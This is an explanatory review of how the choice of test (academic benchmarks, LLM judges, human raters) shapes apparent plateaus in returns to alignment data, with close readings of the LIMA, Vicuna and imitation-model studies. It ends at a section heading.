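# How the choice of evaluation shapes where returns to human alignment data appear to flatten

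## Dose, response and the three kinds of test

Once a language model has learned to produce text, developers use examples called alignment data to make it behave as they want. Each example is either a demonstration (a prompt with a good answer) or a preference comparison (a prompt with two answers and a choice between them). Developers have used from about a thousand examples to more than a million. Good examples cost money, particularly when people write them, so researchers have tried to find the point at which more data stops helping.

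Studies disagree about where returns to human alignment data flatten. In some, quality levels off at around a thousand examples, and in others it keeps rising through the largest set tried. Some studies counted right answers to exam-style questions, some had another language model grade the answers, and some asked people which answer they liked better. Much of the disagreement comes from this choice of test, so the tests need as much explanation as the training.

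### From base model to chat model

Training starts with pretraining, in which a model learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in trillions of tokens of text from the web, books and code. The result is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives. *Lecture 1* of Lambert's 2026 course on what happens after pretraining gives the example prompt "The president of the United States in 2006 was". The base version of Llama 3.1 405B answered George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida and John McCain. Tülu 3 405B, a model with further training, gave Bush's name and the dates of his two terms, then stopped.

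Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the usual first step from one behavior to the other. The model still predicts tokens, but the text now consists of demonstrations. Training raises the probability of each token in the good answer, given the prompt and the answer so far.

Preference comparisons usually come next. A person, or now often another model, picks one of two answers to the same prompt. Developers can use these choices to train a reward model, which tends to score the preferred answer higher. Reinforcement learning then pushes the language model toward answers with high scores. Some newer methods skip the reward model and train the language model directly on the pairs.

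*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later work with InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. For that project, 40 contractors supplied demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts and ranked model outputs for about 33,000. Datasets have grown since then. Lambert puts Tülu 3, from 2024, at roughly a million instruction examples and a million preference examples.

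### Dose, response and score

This section borrows terms from drug trials to discuss how much alignment data is enough. The dose is the amount of alignment data a model trained on. The response is the property that the data is meant to change, such as how reliably the model follows instructions or how often its statements are true. Researchers don't observe the response directly, so they report a score that stands for it. A dose-response curve plots that score against the dose, with other conditions held fixed. A plateau is a range of doses over which the score no longer rises by a meaningful amount. Concluding that the response has also stopped rising requires a further inference.

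The size of a dose depends on the unit used to measure it. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, list two training sets whose answers all came from OpenAI models rather than from people. Alpaca has 52,000 short examples and 4.4 million tokens, while a selection of 3,000 long conversations has 4.8 million tokens. Alpaca is about seventeen times larger by number of examples but slightly smaller by number of tokens. Comparison data has the same problem, since a ranking of four answers to a single prompt contains six pairwise comparisons.

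### Academic benchmarks

An academic benchmark is a fixed set of questions that a program can mark. The best known is MMLU, from *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020), which has 15,908 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, 14,079 of them in the test set. Students gathered the questions from free sources, including practice material for graduate admission and medical licensing exams. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* (2026) describes a format in which five worked questions precede each item and the model chooses among four options, so blind guessing earns about 25%. According to Lambert in *Lecture 12* of the same course, some graders compare the probabilities the model assigns to the options, while others extract the chosen letter from a written answer.

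GSM8K tests arithmetic reasoning. For *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021) had people write 8,500 grade-school problems of two to eight steps, and set about 1,000 aside for testing. Only the final number is graded, so a faulty derivation that reaches the right number still passes. Cobbe and colleagues also ran an early dose-response experiment, fine-tuning GPT-3 models on training sets of different sizes, with three runs for each point. They judged that the largest model would probably need at least a hundred times more data to solve 80% of the test problems. The results showed no plateau on this test, where every item required the skill that the training data taught.

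HumanEval, from *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021), has 164 hand-written programming problems with an average of 7.7 unit tests each. Code counts as correct if it passes the tests.

IFEval comes closer to everyday instruction following. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) presents 541 prompts with 25 kinds of instruction that a program can verify, such as writing a minimum number of words, answering entirely in JSON or using no commas. The strict score is based on the response as written. The loose score also accepts a response that complies after the program removes bold marks or an opening or closing line such as "Sure, here it is". Neither score measures anything else about the answer. For example, one prompt asks who built the first artificial ice rink, in fewer than 487 words, and the program checks the length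 but not whether the response names the right builder.

These tests are cheap to run and repeatable, and a pleasant tone doesn't raise a model's score. But they cover little of what people ask chat models to do. When Ouyang and colleagues sorted their customers' prompts, 45.6% asked for open-ended writing, while only about 6% asked for classification or answers to questions about a supplied text. Labelers preferred the output of the largest InstructGPT model to that of GPT-3, the base model of the same size, 85% of the time. Yet training on preferences lowered scores on several public benchmarks until the team changed the procedure to limit the losses. Someone who looked only at those benchmarks would have concluded that the preference data made the model worse.

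### Suites with a language model as judge

Open-ended answers have no answer key, and human graders are slow and expensive. A language model, called an LLM judge, can instead grade an answer or pick the better of two.

MT-Bench, which Zheng and colleagues built, has 80 questions in eight categories, including writing, math, coding and roleplay. Each question has two turns. In a typical question, the model writes a travel blog post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence begins with the letter A. In the common version of the test, GPT-4 grades each turn from 1 to 10, and a model's score is the average of its 160 grades.

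AlpacaEval compares the model under test with a fixed reference model (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). Both models answer 805 instructions, and a judge, a version of GPT-4 Turbo, reads each pair of answers and outputs a probability that the tested model's answer is better. The win rate is the average of these probabilities, and a model compared with itself gets 50%. *AlpacaFarm* (2023), an earlier project with the same kind of score, explains that a single fixed reference makes different training methods comparable. A later variant of AlpacaEval corrects the win rate for answer length.

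Arena-Hard is a harder suite of the same type. *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) describes how it was filtered from 200,000 prompts that users had typed into a public website down to 500 demanding ones. The judge compares each model's answers with those of GPT-4-0314, an early version of GPT-4, and rates its preference on a five-point scale. It judges every pair twice, once in each order, which makes 1,000 judgments per model.

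Pairs are judged a second time with the answers swapped because judges favor answers in certain positions. Zheng and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer each first-turn question twice, then asked GPT-4 to compare the two similar answers. GPT-4 gave the same verdict in both orders only 65% of the time, and most of its inconsistent verdicts favored the first answer.

### Human preference studies

The raters in a human study may be contractors (as for InstructGPT), specialists, or volunteers. Chatbot Arena, the public website that supplied Arena-Hard's prompts, relies on volunteers. According to *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026), a visitor types any prompt, reads the answers of two unnamed models side by side, and votes for one of them, a tie, or "both are bad". The models' names appear after the vote. The site had collected more than 3 million votes by April 2025, according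 to *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025).

In *Chatbot Arena*, Chiang, Zheng and colleagues (2024) checked the volunteers' votes by having graduate students judge 160 of the site's comparisons again, blind, with a search engine and three to five minutes for each. The volunteers agreed with these experts 73% to 83% of the time, and the experts agreed with each other 79% to 90% of the time. Chiang and colleagues attributed the difference mostly to volunteers who made mistakes or missed factual errors. Quick votes may therefore reflect accuracy only in part, which matters for any study of whether more data makes a model more accurate.

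Raters' standards may also change. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, as its title indicates, is about raters becoming more demanding of the same models. If a study collected votes on its small doses one year and on its large doses the next, such a shift could look like a plateau.

### How well judges match people

Most dose comparisons with open-ended prompts rely on LLM judges, so their value depends on how closely the judge's choices match human ones. Zheng and colleagues collected about 3,000 votes on MT-Bench answers from 58 people, mostly graduate students, and compared them with GPT-4's choices. On first-turn answers, excluding ties, GPT-4 agreed with a randomly chosen person 85% of the time and two randomly chosen people agreed with each other 81% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance.

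Excluding ties raises both agreement figures. It also removes every comparison in which GPT-4 changed its verdict when the answers swapped places, leaving only 859 of 1,343 votes. When the excluded votes are put back and counted as ties, GPT-4 agreed with people 66% of the time and people agreed with each other 63% of the time, against a chance level of 33%. The small lead over the human figure doesn't make GPT-4 the better judge, because the way agreement is calculated can make agreement among humans look low, as Zheng and colleagues point out. If three people vote A, A and B, only one of the three pairs agrees, while a judge that votes A agrees with two of the three people.

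For dose-response work, the average agreement between GPT-4 and people matters less than how much that agreement varies. It ranged from about 70% for models with similar win rates to nearly 100% for models with very different ones. GPT-4 was also more consistent when the models were further apart. It gave the same verdict after the order of the answers was swapped 67.5% of the time when comparing GPT-3.5 with Claude-v1, a close rival, and 98.8% of the time when comparing GPT-3.5 with the base model LLaMA-13B.

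Two models that differ only in having trained on 8,000 or 16,000 examples are closely matched, probably more so than any two rival products, so the 70% figure is the relevant one for them. As a rough calculation, suppose that people prefer the higher dose 60% of the time and that the judge reverses 30% of human verdicts at random. The judge's win rate for the higher dose is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.54, so its margin above 50% shrinks from ten points to four. Real errors are unlikely to be random. A judge that favors long answers would shift the result toward whichever dose produced longer ones, and adding prompts would not correct this.

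### Win rates and the ceiling

A win rate has a further property that matters for plateaus: it cannot go above 100%. The standard way to relate win rates to the strength of models is the Bradley-Terry model, which Chiang and colleagues use to rank the models in Chatbot Arena. Each model gets one number for its strength. If model A has strength *a* and model B has strength *b*, then

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + e^(*b* − *a*))

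The difference *a* − *b* is the log-odds of a win, the natural logarithm of the chance of winning divided by the chance of losing. Reward models normally use the same formula, with rewards in place of strengths.

In a hypothetical case, the reference model is trained on 1,000 examples, and each doubling of the data adds 0.5 to the log-odds of beating it.

| Examples | Log-odds of winning | Win rate | Gain in points |
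|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0 | 50% | |
| 2,000 | 0.5 | 62% | 12 |
| 4,000 | 1.0 | 73% | 11 |
| 8,000 | 1.5 | 82% | 9 |
| 16,000 | 2.0 | 88% | 6 |
| 32,000 | 2.5 | 92% | 4 |

The underlying gain is the same at every step, but the win rate flattens, and a reader who saw only the third column might place the start of a plateau around 16,000 examples. Log-odds are a convenient scale for strength, though not necessarily the only right one. Even a constant gain per doubling means falling returns per example, because the first step in the table takes 1,000 new examples and the last takes 16,000. The flattening of the win rate adds to this decline.

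The same compression happens at the bottom of the scale. Dubois and colleagues found that the small model Alpaca-7B won 2.6% of the time against GPT-4 Turbo. A gain of half a unit of log-odds, which adds 12 points in the middle of the scale, would raise that to about 4.2%. AlpacaEval originally used the much weaker text-davinci-003 as its reference, and the change to GPT-4 Turbo pushed many small models into this low range. *Better Alignment with Instruction Back-and-Forth Translation* (2024) left its results against the new reference out of the main text because the win rates were too close to distinguish the training sets.

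### Four causes of a flat curve

When a score stops rising, the model may have stopped improving because it has nothing left to learn from more examples of the same kind. One would expect this if pretraining supplies nearly all of a model's knowledge and alignment data only selects the format of its answers, as the 2023 paper *LIMA* proposed.

A ceiling on scores produces the same flat line while the model is still improving. Win rates are the clearest case, but grades out of 10 and benchmarks also have a maximum. For benchmarks, the practical maximum is often below 100% because some of the official answers are wrong. According to Lambert, most benchmarks saturate at 90% to 95%.

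A test can also fail to sample what improved. Chiang and colleagues compared GPT-4 with Llama-2-70b-chat on 30 prompts from each of several topics, with GPT-4 Turbo as the judge. GPT-4 won 96.7% of the time on Python game programming and 53.3% on movie recommendations. With 30 prompts, the 95% margin of error is about 18 points either way at an even score, but the two topics differ by 43 points. A test made up only of movie questions would have shown the models as nearly equal. The choice of test also affects conclusions about how much data is enough. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), small selected subsets of a training set raised scores on benchmarks of knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset consistently did better on IFEval.

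Finally, noise can hide a real gain. Li and colleagues calculated how often a suite can separate two models, meaning that the models' 95% confidence intervals do not overlap. Among 20 leading chat models, MT-Bench separated 22.6% of the pairs, AlpacaEval with length correction 83.2%, and Arena-Hard 87.4%. Those were different companies' products, and models trained on neighboring doses will usually be harder to separate. The last step in the table above is a gain from 88% to 92%. If every prompt yields an independent win or loss, the standard error of that difference is about 4.7 points with 80 prompts, which is more than the gain itself, and about 1.5 points with 805.

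Rerunning a test on an unchanged model also changes the score, because models usually sample their answers at random. Lambert reports standard deviations of 0.22 points for MMLU, 0.88 for IFEval and 1.24 for a recent version of AlpacaEval, and treats a gap of about one point between two published scores as noise. Training adds variation too, so two models fine-tuned on different random samples of 2,000 examples will not score exactly the same. A study that trains one model per dose cannot separate that difference from the effect of the dose.

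## LIMA and the plateau between 2,000 and 32,000 examples

The claim that about a thousand examples are enough goes back to *LIMA* ("Less Is More for Alignment"), in which Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) reported that a large pretrained model needed only 1,000 carefully chosen demonstrations to compete with commercial chatbots. The fine-tuned model is also called LIMA. Textbooks still teach the result. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) states as a principle that 1,000 curated examples can match more than 50,000 noisy ones. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) illustrates the result with a student who learns more from a few good examples than from hundreds of poor ones.

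Zhou and colleagues explained their result with the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge and capabilities in pretraining and that alignment teaches it which format to use with people. If that is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to align a model.

The evidence comes from two very different experiments. In one, people compared the finished model, which has 65 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), with five other systems. In the other, the only one that varied the amount of training data, a language model graded a series of much smaller models.

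### The thousand examples

Zhou and colleagues took 750 of their examples from community websites. Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, supplied 400, half of them on science and technology. Another 200 were how-to articles from wikiHow, and 150 were stories and poems from a Reddit forum for writing prompts. The team wrote 200 more prompts with answers themselves and lightly edited 50 examples from Super-Natural Instructions, a collection of language tasks such as summarizing and paraphrasing. People wrote nearly all of the answers, unlike those in Alpaca.

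The LIMA team took highly rated questions from Stack Exchange and kept the top answer only if it had a score of at least 10. A program then dropped answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that mentioned other answers. The writers kept a uniform tone in their own 200 answers, often acknowledging the question before answering it. The answers therefore resembled each other in style while the prompts varied widely, in keeping with the hypothesis.

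LIMA's training set has only a thousand examples, but they are long, totaling roughly 750,000 tokens. wikiHow supplies a fifth of the examples and almost half of the tokens. Alpaca has 52 times as many examples but only about six times as many tokens, according to the token count that Zheng and colleagues give.

### The human study

To compare LIMA with other systems, Zhou and colleagues collected 300 test prompts, writing 230 themselves and taking 70 from Reddit. Two separate groups within the team wrote the training and test prompts, though they had significant contact beforehand. Each system answered every prompt once, in April 2023. Crowd workers read pairs of answers in random order, without the systems' names, and judged whether either answer was significantly better.

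| Compared with | LIMA better | Neither | Other system better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53% | 21% | 26% |
| DaVinci003 (OpenAI) | 44% | 21% | 35% |
| Bard (Google) | 33% | 25% | 42% |
| Claude (Anthropic) | 24% | 22% | 54% |
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | 18% | 25% | 57% |

The paper's best-known figures add LIMA's wins and ties, the first two columns. LIMA was equal to or preferred over GPT-4 in 43% of cases, Bard in 58% and DaVinci003 in 65%. By the same count, GPT-4 was equal to or preferred over LIMA in 82% of cases. *MetaAI*, a critique posted on an online forum, estimates how the raters would have split if ties had not been allowed, assuming that the strength of their preferences follows a normal distribution. LIMA's share would be 29% against GPT-4, 34% against Claude, 45% against Bard, 54% against DaVinci003 and 64% against Alpaca.

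These are still good results for 1,000 demonstrations with no preference training, particularly against DaVinci003, which OpenAI had trained with human feedback. GPT-4, given the same instructions as the crowd workers, ranked the opponents in nearly the same order. When it compared LIMA's answers with its own, it rated LIMA lower than the crowd workers had, judging it equal or better in 34% of cases.

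None of these comparisons isolates the effect of the amount of data. DaVinci003, Bard, Claude and GPT-4 differ from LIMA in their base models, their training methods and the amount and kind of their data. Alpaca 65B comes closest, because Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned it themselves from the same base model, LLaMA 65B. But an OpenAI model wrote the answers in Alpaca's training data, and an average Alpaca example is about a ninth as long as one of LIMA's. LIMA's win over Alpaca shows that a small set of long, human-written examples can beat a large set of short, machine-written ones. To learn whether LIMA had reached a plateau, the team would have needed to train the 65B model on, say, 4,000 or 16,000 examples of the same quality and have people compare the results.

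### The dose curve

The plateau appears in a different experiment, on a LLaMA model with 7 billion parameters. Zhou and colleagues trained separate copies of it on 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 examples from filtered Stack Exchange data. Each copy answered every test prompt five times, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, graded the helpfulness of each answer from 1 to 6. The average grade did not improve as the training set grew from 2,000 to 32,000 examples.

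The curve starts at 2,000 examples because the 7B model trained less stably on 1,000, so it doesn't show any gain from the first 2,000. Zhou and colleagues therefore tested 1,000 examples on one model and the plateau on another, with different data and a different kind of rater. The familiar claim that quality levels off at a thousand examples combines the two results.

The flat line is real evidence about the range from 2,000 to 32,000 examples. An ordinary ceiling effect doesn't explain it, since a model trained on 2,000 filtered examples averaged 3.83, well below the maximum of 6. The grades were also sensitive to the choice of training set, since the average fell to 3.33 when the team used 2,000 unfiltered Stack Exchange examples instead. If another 30,000 filtered examples had helped as much as filtering did, the curve would very probably have risen.

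The plateau doesn't rule out smaller gains, or gains that the grades didn't measure. It was also observed with data from only one source, Stack Exchange, which has no email drafting, role-play or conversation over several turns. A larger sample therefore adds more questions and answers of a similar form, whereas a mixed dataset might have kept adding something new as it grew.

Two features of the design may have limited the models trained on the larger sets. All the models were trained with the settings that Zhou and colleagues had used for 1,000 examples, which may not be the best for 32,000. The original recipe also took the highest-rated questions first. If the team followed it for the larger sets, each doubling added lower-rated questions, and average quality may have fallen. The decline may have been slight, because every answer still had to pass the filters, but it would work against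 any benefit from more data.

### What the grades measured

GPT-3.5 was a weak judge for its time. Zheng and colleagues took 23 answers with numbered lists and padded each list with a rephrased copy of its items. GPT-3.5 preferred the padded answer 91.3% of the time, compared with 8.7% for GPT-4. On about 3,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, with ties included, GPT-3.5 agreed with people 54% of the time and GPT-4 agreed 64% of the time. Chance agreement would be 33%.

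Those tests used pairs of answers, while Zhou and colleagues had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade answers one at a time. Grading answers singly removes any effect of order, but Zheng and colleagues warn that it may miss subtle differences between two models, which is a risk when comparing models trained on adjacent dataset sizes. On 50 pairs of answers, Zhou and colleagues found that GPT-4 agreed with crowd workers 78% of the time, and crowd workers agreed with each other 82% of the time. Because this check tested GPT-4's choices between paired answers, it doesn't validate the GPT-3.5 Turbo grades used to plot quality against the number of training examples.

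The grading instructions further limit what the curve measures. A 3 goes to an answer that is relevant, clear and complete but may lack detail. A 4 requires detail, with some repetition allowed. A 5 adds insight but allows poor organization, and a 6 requires a logical order made explicit with headings, bullet points or numbered lists. None of the six descriptions mentions correctness. If the model trained on 32,000 examples had made half as many factual errors as the one trained on 2,000, in answers of the same length and layout, a judge that followed the instructions literally could have given both the same grades. GPT-3.5 Turbo might have penalized some of the errors anyway.

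An academic benchmark could have tested for such a difference, and *MetaAI* criticizes the paper for not including one. A commenter replied that human evaluation is generally better than most benchmarks, because models may have seen the test questions in training and some benchmarks are badly built. That partly justifies the comparison with GPT-4 and Bard, which people judged, but not the dose curve, because nobody compared the 2,000-example model's answers with the 32,000-example model's.

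Lambert makes a broader objection in his Interconnects essay *Elicitation, the simplest way to understand post-training*. He writes that a few thousand examples can change a model substantially and raise its scores on a narrow set of chat evaluations, such as AlpacaEval, MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena, but that the gains do not always carry over to harder capabilities. He puts the industry norm for instruction tuning at roughly a million prompts. On this view, LIMA's human study and its test of different dataset sizes share a weakness, since both reward the conversational style that a model picks up first.

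### Quality and diversity in place of quantity

Zhou and colleagues concluded that the returns to alignment data depend more on prompt diversity and answer quality than on quantity alone. They tested diversity and quality on the 7B model, with the number of examples fixed at 2,000.

| Training data | Prompts | Answers | Average grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange, filtered | Varied | High quality | 3.83 |
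| wikiHow | All "how to" questions | High quality | 3.49 |
| Stack Exchange, unfiltered | Varied | Mixed quality | 3.33 |

The half-point gain from filtering is the largest effect in these experiments. The "quality" filters selected for votes, length and an impersonal style together, so the experiment cannot separate their contributions. GPT-3.5, the judge, tends to grade long answers higher, so the minimum length may have raised the grades as much as the votes did. But length can't be the whole explanation, because the model trained on wikiHow articles got lower grades even though those articles are more than three times as long as the Stack Exchange answers in LIMA's training set.

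The evidence on diversity is weaker. It is a single comparison of two websites, which Zhou and colleagues acknowledge may differ in other ways that affect the result. Increasing the Stack Exchange data from 2,000 to 32,000 examples also increased diversity in one sense, because the larger set covers far more questions. The conclusion therefore holds only if diversity means a wider range of kinds of request rather than more distinct prompts. The paper does not test this directly by varying that range within one source at several dataset sizes, so the claim that diversity matters more than quantity is a reasonable conjecture from a 0.34-point difference.

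### Dialogues, formats and refusals

In other experiments in the same paper, adding a few examples produced large gains when those examples taught something new. LIMA's training set contained no conversations, and in six of ten live chats the model stopped following the prompt within three exchanges. Zhou and colleagues then collected 30 multi-turn dialogues, ten they wrote themselves and 20 adapted from Stack Exchange comments, and retrained the base model on all 1,030 examples. The share of excellent replies rose from 45.2% to 76.1%, and failures fell from 15 in 42 turns to 1 in 46. Seven of the new model's ten conversations were significantly better overall than the original model's, and three were tied.

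The test had only ten conversations, but the change is large. Zhou and colleagues take it as support for their hypothesis that a model that learns to converse from 30 examples must have had most of the ability already. That is plausible, but the result is also compatible with a thousand examples having been too few. Adding 3% more data largely fixed the original set's weakness in conversation, while a sixteenfold increase in Stack Exchange data did not improve the grades on single answers. Neither result can be predicted from the other, because the experiment that varied the amount of Stack Exchange data did not include dialogues in training or testing.

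Output format followed the same pattern. An early version of LIMA, trained on 994 examples, could not reliably follow requests for a particular structure, such as a marketing plan with named parts. Adding six training examples with such constraints clearly improved the results, even for marketing plans, which none of the six contained. The paper illustrates this with two pairs of outputs but gives no score.

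Safety was the least settled of these abilities. The training set included 13 prompts with some degree of toxicity or ill intent, paired with answers that partly or fully refused and explained why. LIMA responded safely to 80% of 30 sensitive test prompts. Four of its six unsafe answers were to the ten prompts with malicious intent. It refused to give out a celebrity's address, but it was more likely to answer unsafely when the intent was implicit. When asked how to drug a neighbor's barking dog, it recommended a medicine and gave guidelines for using it.

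With only 30 prompts, the true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 8% to 39%, and even the low end would be poor for a public chatbot. Zhou and colleagues did not run these prompts on any other system, as *MetaAI* points out, or on versions of LIMA trained with different numbers of safety examples. Their results therefore don't show whether 100 safety examples would have halved the failures or left them unchanged. The average helpfulness grade doesn't show this either, since a few dangerous answers barely change an average over hundreds of prompts.

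### Perplexity and judged quality

Researchers in machine learning usually watch a model's loss on data held out from training. For language models they often report it as perplexity,

PPL = exp(−(1/*N*) Σ log *p*(token))

where *p* is the probability that the model gave to each of the *N* tokens that actually came next. A perplexity of 8 means that the model was, on average, as uncertain as if it had to pick among eight equally likely tokens. Lower is better, and a rise during training normally signals overfitting: the model is memorizing its examples at the expense of new text.

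As LIMA trained, its perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange examples rose, but so did the quality of its answers as graded by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhou and colleagues saw similar trends in models of 7 and 30 billion parameters. The comparison is between training steps on the same data, so it doesn't measure the returns to adding examples. It does show that the choice of score matters, because someone relying on perplexity would have stopped training while the graded quality was still improving.

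One possible explanation is that repeated passes over a thousand examples make a model more certain of its wording. Perplexity heavily penalizes that certainty whenever a human writer chose different words, even though the model's own answer may be just as good. Zhou and colleagues gave up on perplexity as a guide and chose the final version of LIMA by hand from between the 5th and 10th passes, using 50 development prompts.

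### Enough for which level of performance

Critics have read the superficial alignment hypothesis as a prediction that performance should level off after a few examples. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) argues against the hypothesis on this reading, and found that a newer model learned far more about a specific task from 1,000 examples of it than from LIMA's 1,000. But a few examples can produce a strong model even if more examples would improve it further. The original claim, that one could "sufficiently tune" a model with a small set, doesn't specify what level of performance is sufficient.

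Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, supply the missing term. They define the complexity of a task *T*, given a model with weights *θ*, as the length of the shortest program that uses the model and reaches a score of at least *δ*:

C(*T*_δ | *θ*) = min { length(*P*) : score(*P* with access to *θ*) ≥ *δ* }

A program may contain compressed training examples, a small set of added weights, or just a prompt. The hypothesis is then that many tasks that would need a long program without the model need only a short one with it. The length needed depends on *δ*. No procedure can compute the true minimum length, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues search for good programs and report upper bounds.

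On GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school math, a program of 4,358 bits (about half a kilobyte) brought the base model Olmo3-32B to 72.2%. A program about the size of a single image file reached 78.4%, and the largest programs tested did not improve on that substantially. The researchers suggest that saturating the task may take considerably more information. A smaller model, SmolLM3, plateaued on the same benchmark only with a program of about 6.2 gigabytes. Performance can therefore rise sharply at first and flatten only much later, and LIMA's 1,000 examples are evidence mainly about the early gains.

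## Shared ChatGPT conversations, with flat ratings and conflicting benchmark curves

LIMA's dose curve depended on one model's grades, with no academic benchmark for comparison. Two other studies from 2023 varied the amount of data and used both model grades and academic benchmarks, and one of them also used human raters. Both teams fine-tuned LLaMA models on conversations from ShareGPT, a website where people post their exchanges with ChatGPT. People wrote the prompts, but OpenAI's models wrote the answers, so the results may not hold for answers written by people.

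In both studies, the ratings of open-ended answers stopped rising early. MMLU scores rose with the amount of data in one study and stayed flat or fell in the other.

### Vicuna at three doses

Zheng and colleagues also trained a chat model called Vicuna. They cleaned the ShareGPT data down to 125,000 conversations and split the long ones into segments short enough for the model to process, which gave a full training set of 257,000 segments. A reduced version keeps only the opening exchanges, and a small "selected" set has 3,000 conversations. They trained a 7B model on each of the three sets.

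| Training data | Tokens | MMLU | TruthfulQA | MT-Bench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model LLaMA-7B) | – | 35.2 | 0.22 | 2.74 |
| Selected conversations | 4.8 million | 37.3 | 0.32 | 5.95 |
| Opening exchanges only | 184 million | 44.1 | 0.30 | 6.04 |
| All conversations | 370 million | 47.1 | 0.32 | 6.00 |

TruthfulQA tests whether a model avoids common misconceptions, and this version is multiple choice.

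Zheng and colleagues concluded that MMLU gains grow with the amount of data, while a model can quickly learn a style that GPT-4 prefers from a small, high-quality set. They recommended using both kinds of test because no single benchmark could establish a model's quality.

MT-Bench scores for the three doses differ by at most 0.09 points, even though the largest dose has 77 times as many tokens as the smallest. Higher scores were possible, since Vicuna-13B scored 6.39 and GPT-4 scored 8.99. But if single grades have a standard deviation of about 3 points, which is plausible on this scale, the standard error of an average of 160 grades is about 0.24. A real gain of a few tenths of a point could easily have gone unnoticed.

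TruthfulQA scores also flattened, although it is an academic benchmark with fixed answers. The smallest amount of data raised the score by ten points, and larger amounts added nothing. The dip to 0.30 is within the noise for a test of about 800 questions. MMLU has 14,000 questions, so its gains of seven and three points as the data increased are too large to be explained by which questions were included, though each amount of data had only one training run.

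### Quality and dose changed together

Zheng and colleagues chose the small set deliberately rather than sampling the large one at random. They took segments with at least three turns written by GPT-4, the strongest model then available in ChatGPT, sorted them into 3,000 clusters of similar conversations, and kept the central one from each. The selected set therefore had a better teacher model, more turns and deliberate variety.

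The selection matters most for MT-Bench. If 3,000 random conversations had produced a score of 5.5, the curve would have risen with the amount of data, and the apparent plateau would be due to the small set's higher quality making up for its size. Zheng and colleagues didn't train on a random sample of that size, so their results can't rule this out. The selection is less of a problem for the MMLU result, because the small set did worse there despite its higher quality.

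The amount of training also varied. The team made five passes over the selected set and three over the others, always with 128 sequences per update, which comes to about 120 updates for the selected set and about 6,000 for each of the others. Some of the MMLU gain may come from the longer training. Training a model for many more passes on the 3,000 conversations would have helped to separate this effect from that of the data.

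Moving from opening exchanges to whole conversations doubles the number of tokens but leaves the number of examples at 257,000. It also changes the kind of data, since only the full set taught the model to handle follow-up questions. Half of MT-Bench consists of follow-ups, yet the model trained on opening exchanges scored as high as the one trained on everything. *Chatbot Arena Leaderboard Week 8* (2023), a post by LMSYS, the group behind Vicuna, reports that Vicuna-7B averaged 6.69 on first turns and 5.30 on second turns. A combined average could hide a gain on follow-ups if first-turn grades fell slightly. Scores by turn for the other two versions would show whether this happened.

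The Alpaca dataset has almost the same number of tokens as the selected conversations. Alpaca-7B scored higher than the model trained on the selected conversations on MMLU (40.1 against 37.3) but lower on MT-Bench (4.54 against 5.95). Even with similar amounts of data, which dataset is better depends on the test.

### ChatGPT's imitators and their human raters

In early 2023, several developers reported that open models trained on ChatGPT's answers had nearly caught up with it. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) tested this by training such models, which they called imitation models, on increasing amounts of ChatGPT's output.

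Their main dataset combined about 50,000 ShareGPT dialogues with 27,000 ChatGPT answers from a research corpus and 10,000 exchanges with ChatGPT bots on the chat platform Discord. They trained GPT-2 (1.5 billion parameters) and LLaMA (7 and 13 billion) on 0.3 million to 150 million tokens. The curves of performance against amount of training data are for the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA.

For the human ratings, 71 crowd workers compared the imitation models' answers with ChatGPT's on 255 prompts. They didn't know which model wrote which answer, and they could call a tie. Three workers rated each pair, and the majority decided the result. The workers rated about 70% of the imitation answers as equal to or better than ChatGPT's.

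The crowd workers' ratings quickly leveled off as the imitation data grew. GPT-4's ratings of answers to the same prompts were also roughly flat, though it favored ChatGPT slightly more than the workers did. Using human raters therefore doesn't guarantee that the curve will rise for longer. On these prompts, a team that replaced its LLM judge with crowd workers would have reached the same conclusion about when to stop collecting data.

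One possible cause of the plateau in human ratings is that the workers may have already found the 13B model as good as ChatGPT, and there is little reason to expect a model trained to copy ChatGPT to go far beyond it. If raters find two models equally good, the share of answers rated equal or better is 50% plus half the share of ties, which is 62.5% with ties on a quarter of the prompts and 70% with ties on 40%. Ratings rose with the size of the base model, so the workers could tell weak imitations from strong ones. But 13B was the largest size tested, so it is unclear whether any imitation model could have scored well above 70%.

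The sample was also small. With 255 prompts, the standard error of a 70% score is about 3 points, so an improvement of 5 points between two amounts of data would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The choice of prompts may have hidden progress, or a lack of it. Gudibande and colleagues sensibly removed coding and non-English prompts from the human test because crowd workers could not review them reliably. But when the team sorted 50 ShareGPT queries by hand, 16% were about coding. Errors in code can often be demonstrated by running it, so they are less likely to go unnoticed than errors in an explanation. The human test therefore left out an area where ChatGPT's lead was large and checkable, and its 70% result doesn't describe the full range of ShareGPT users' requests.

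### Style copied, facts not

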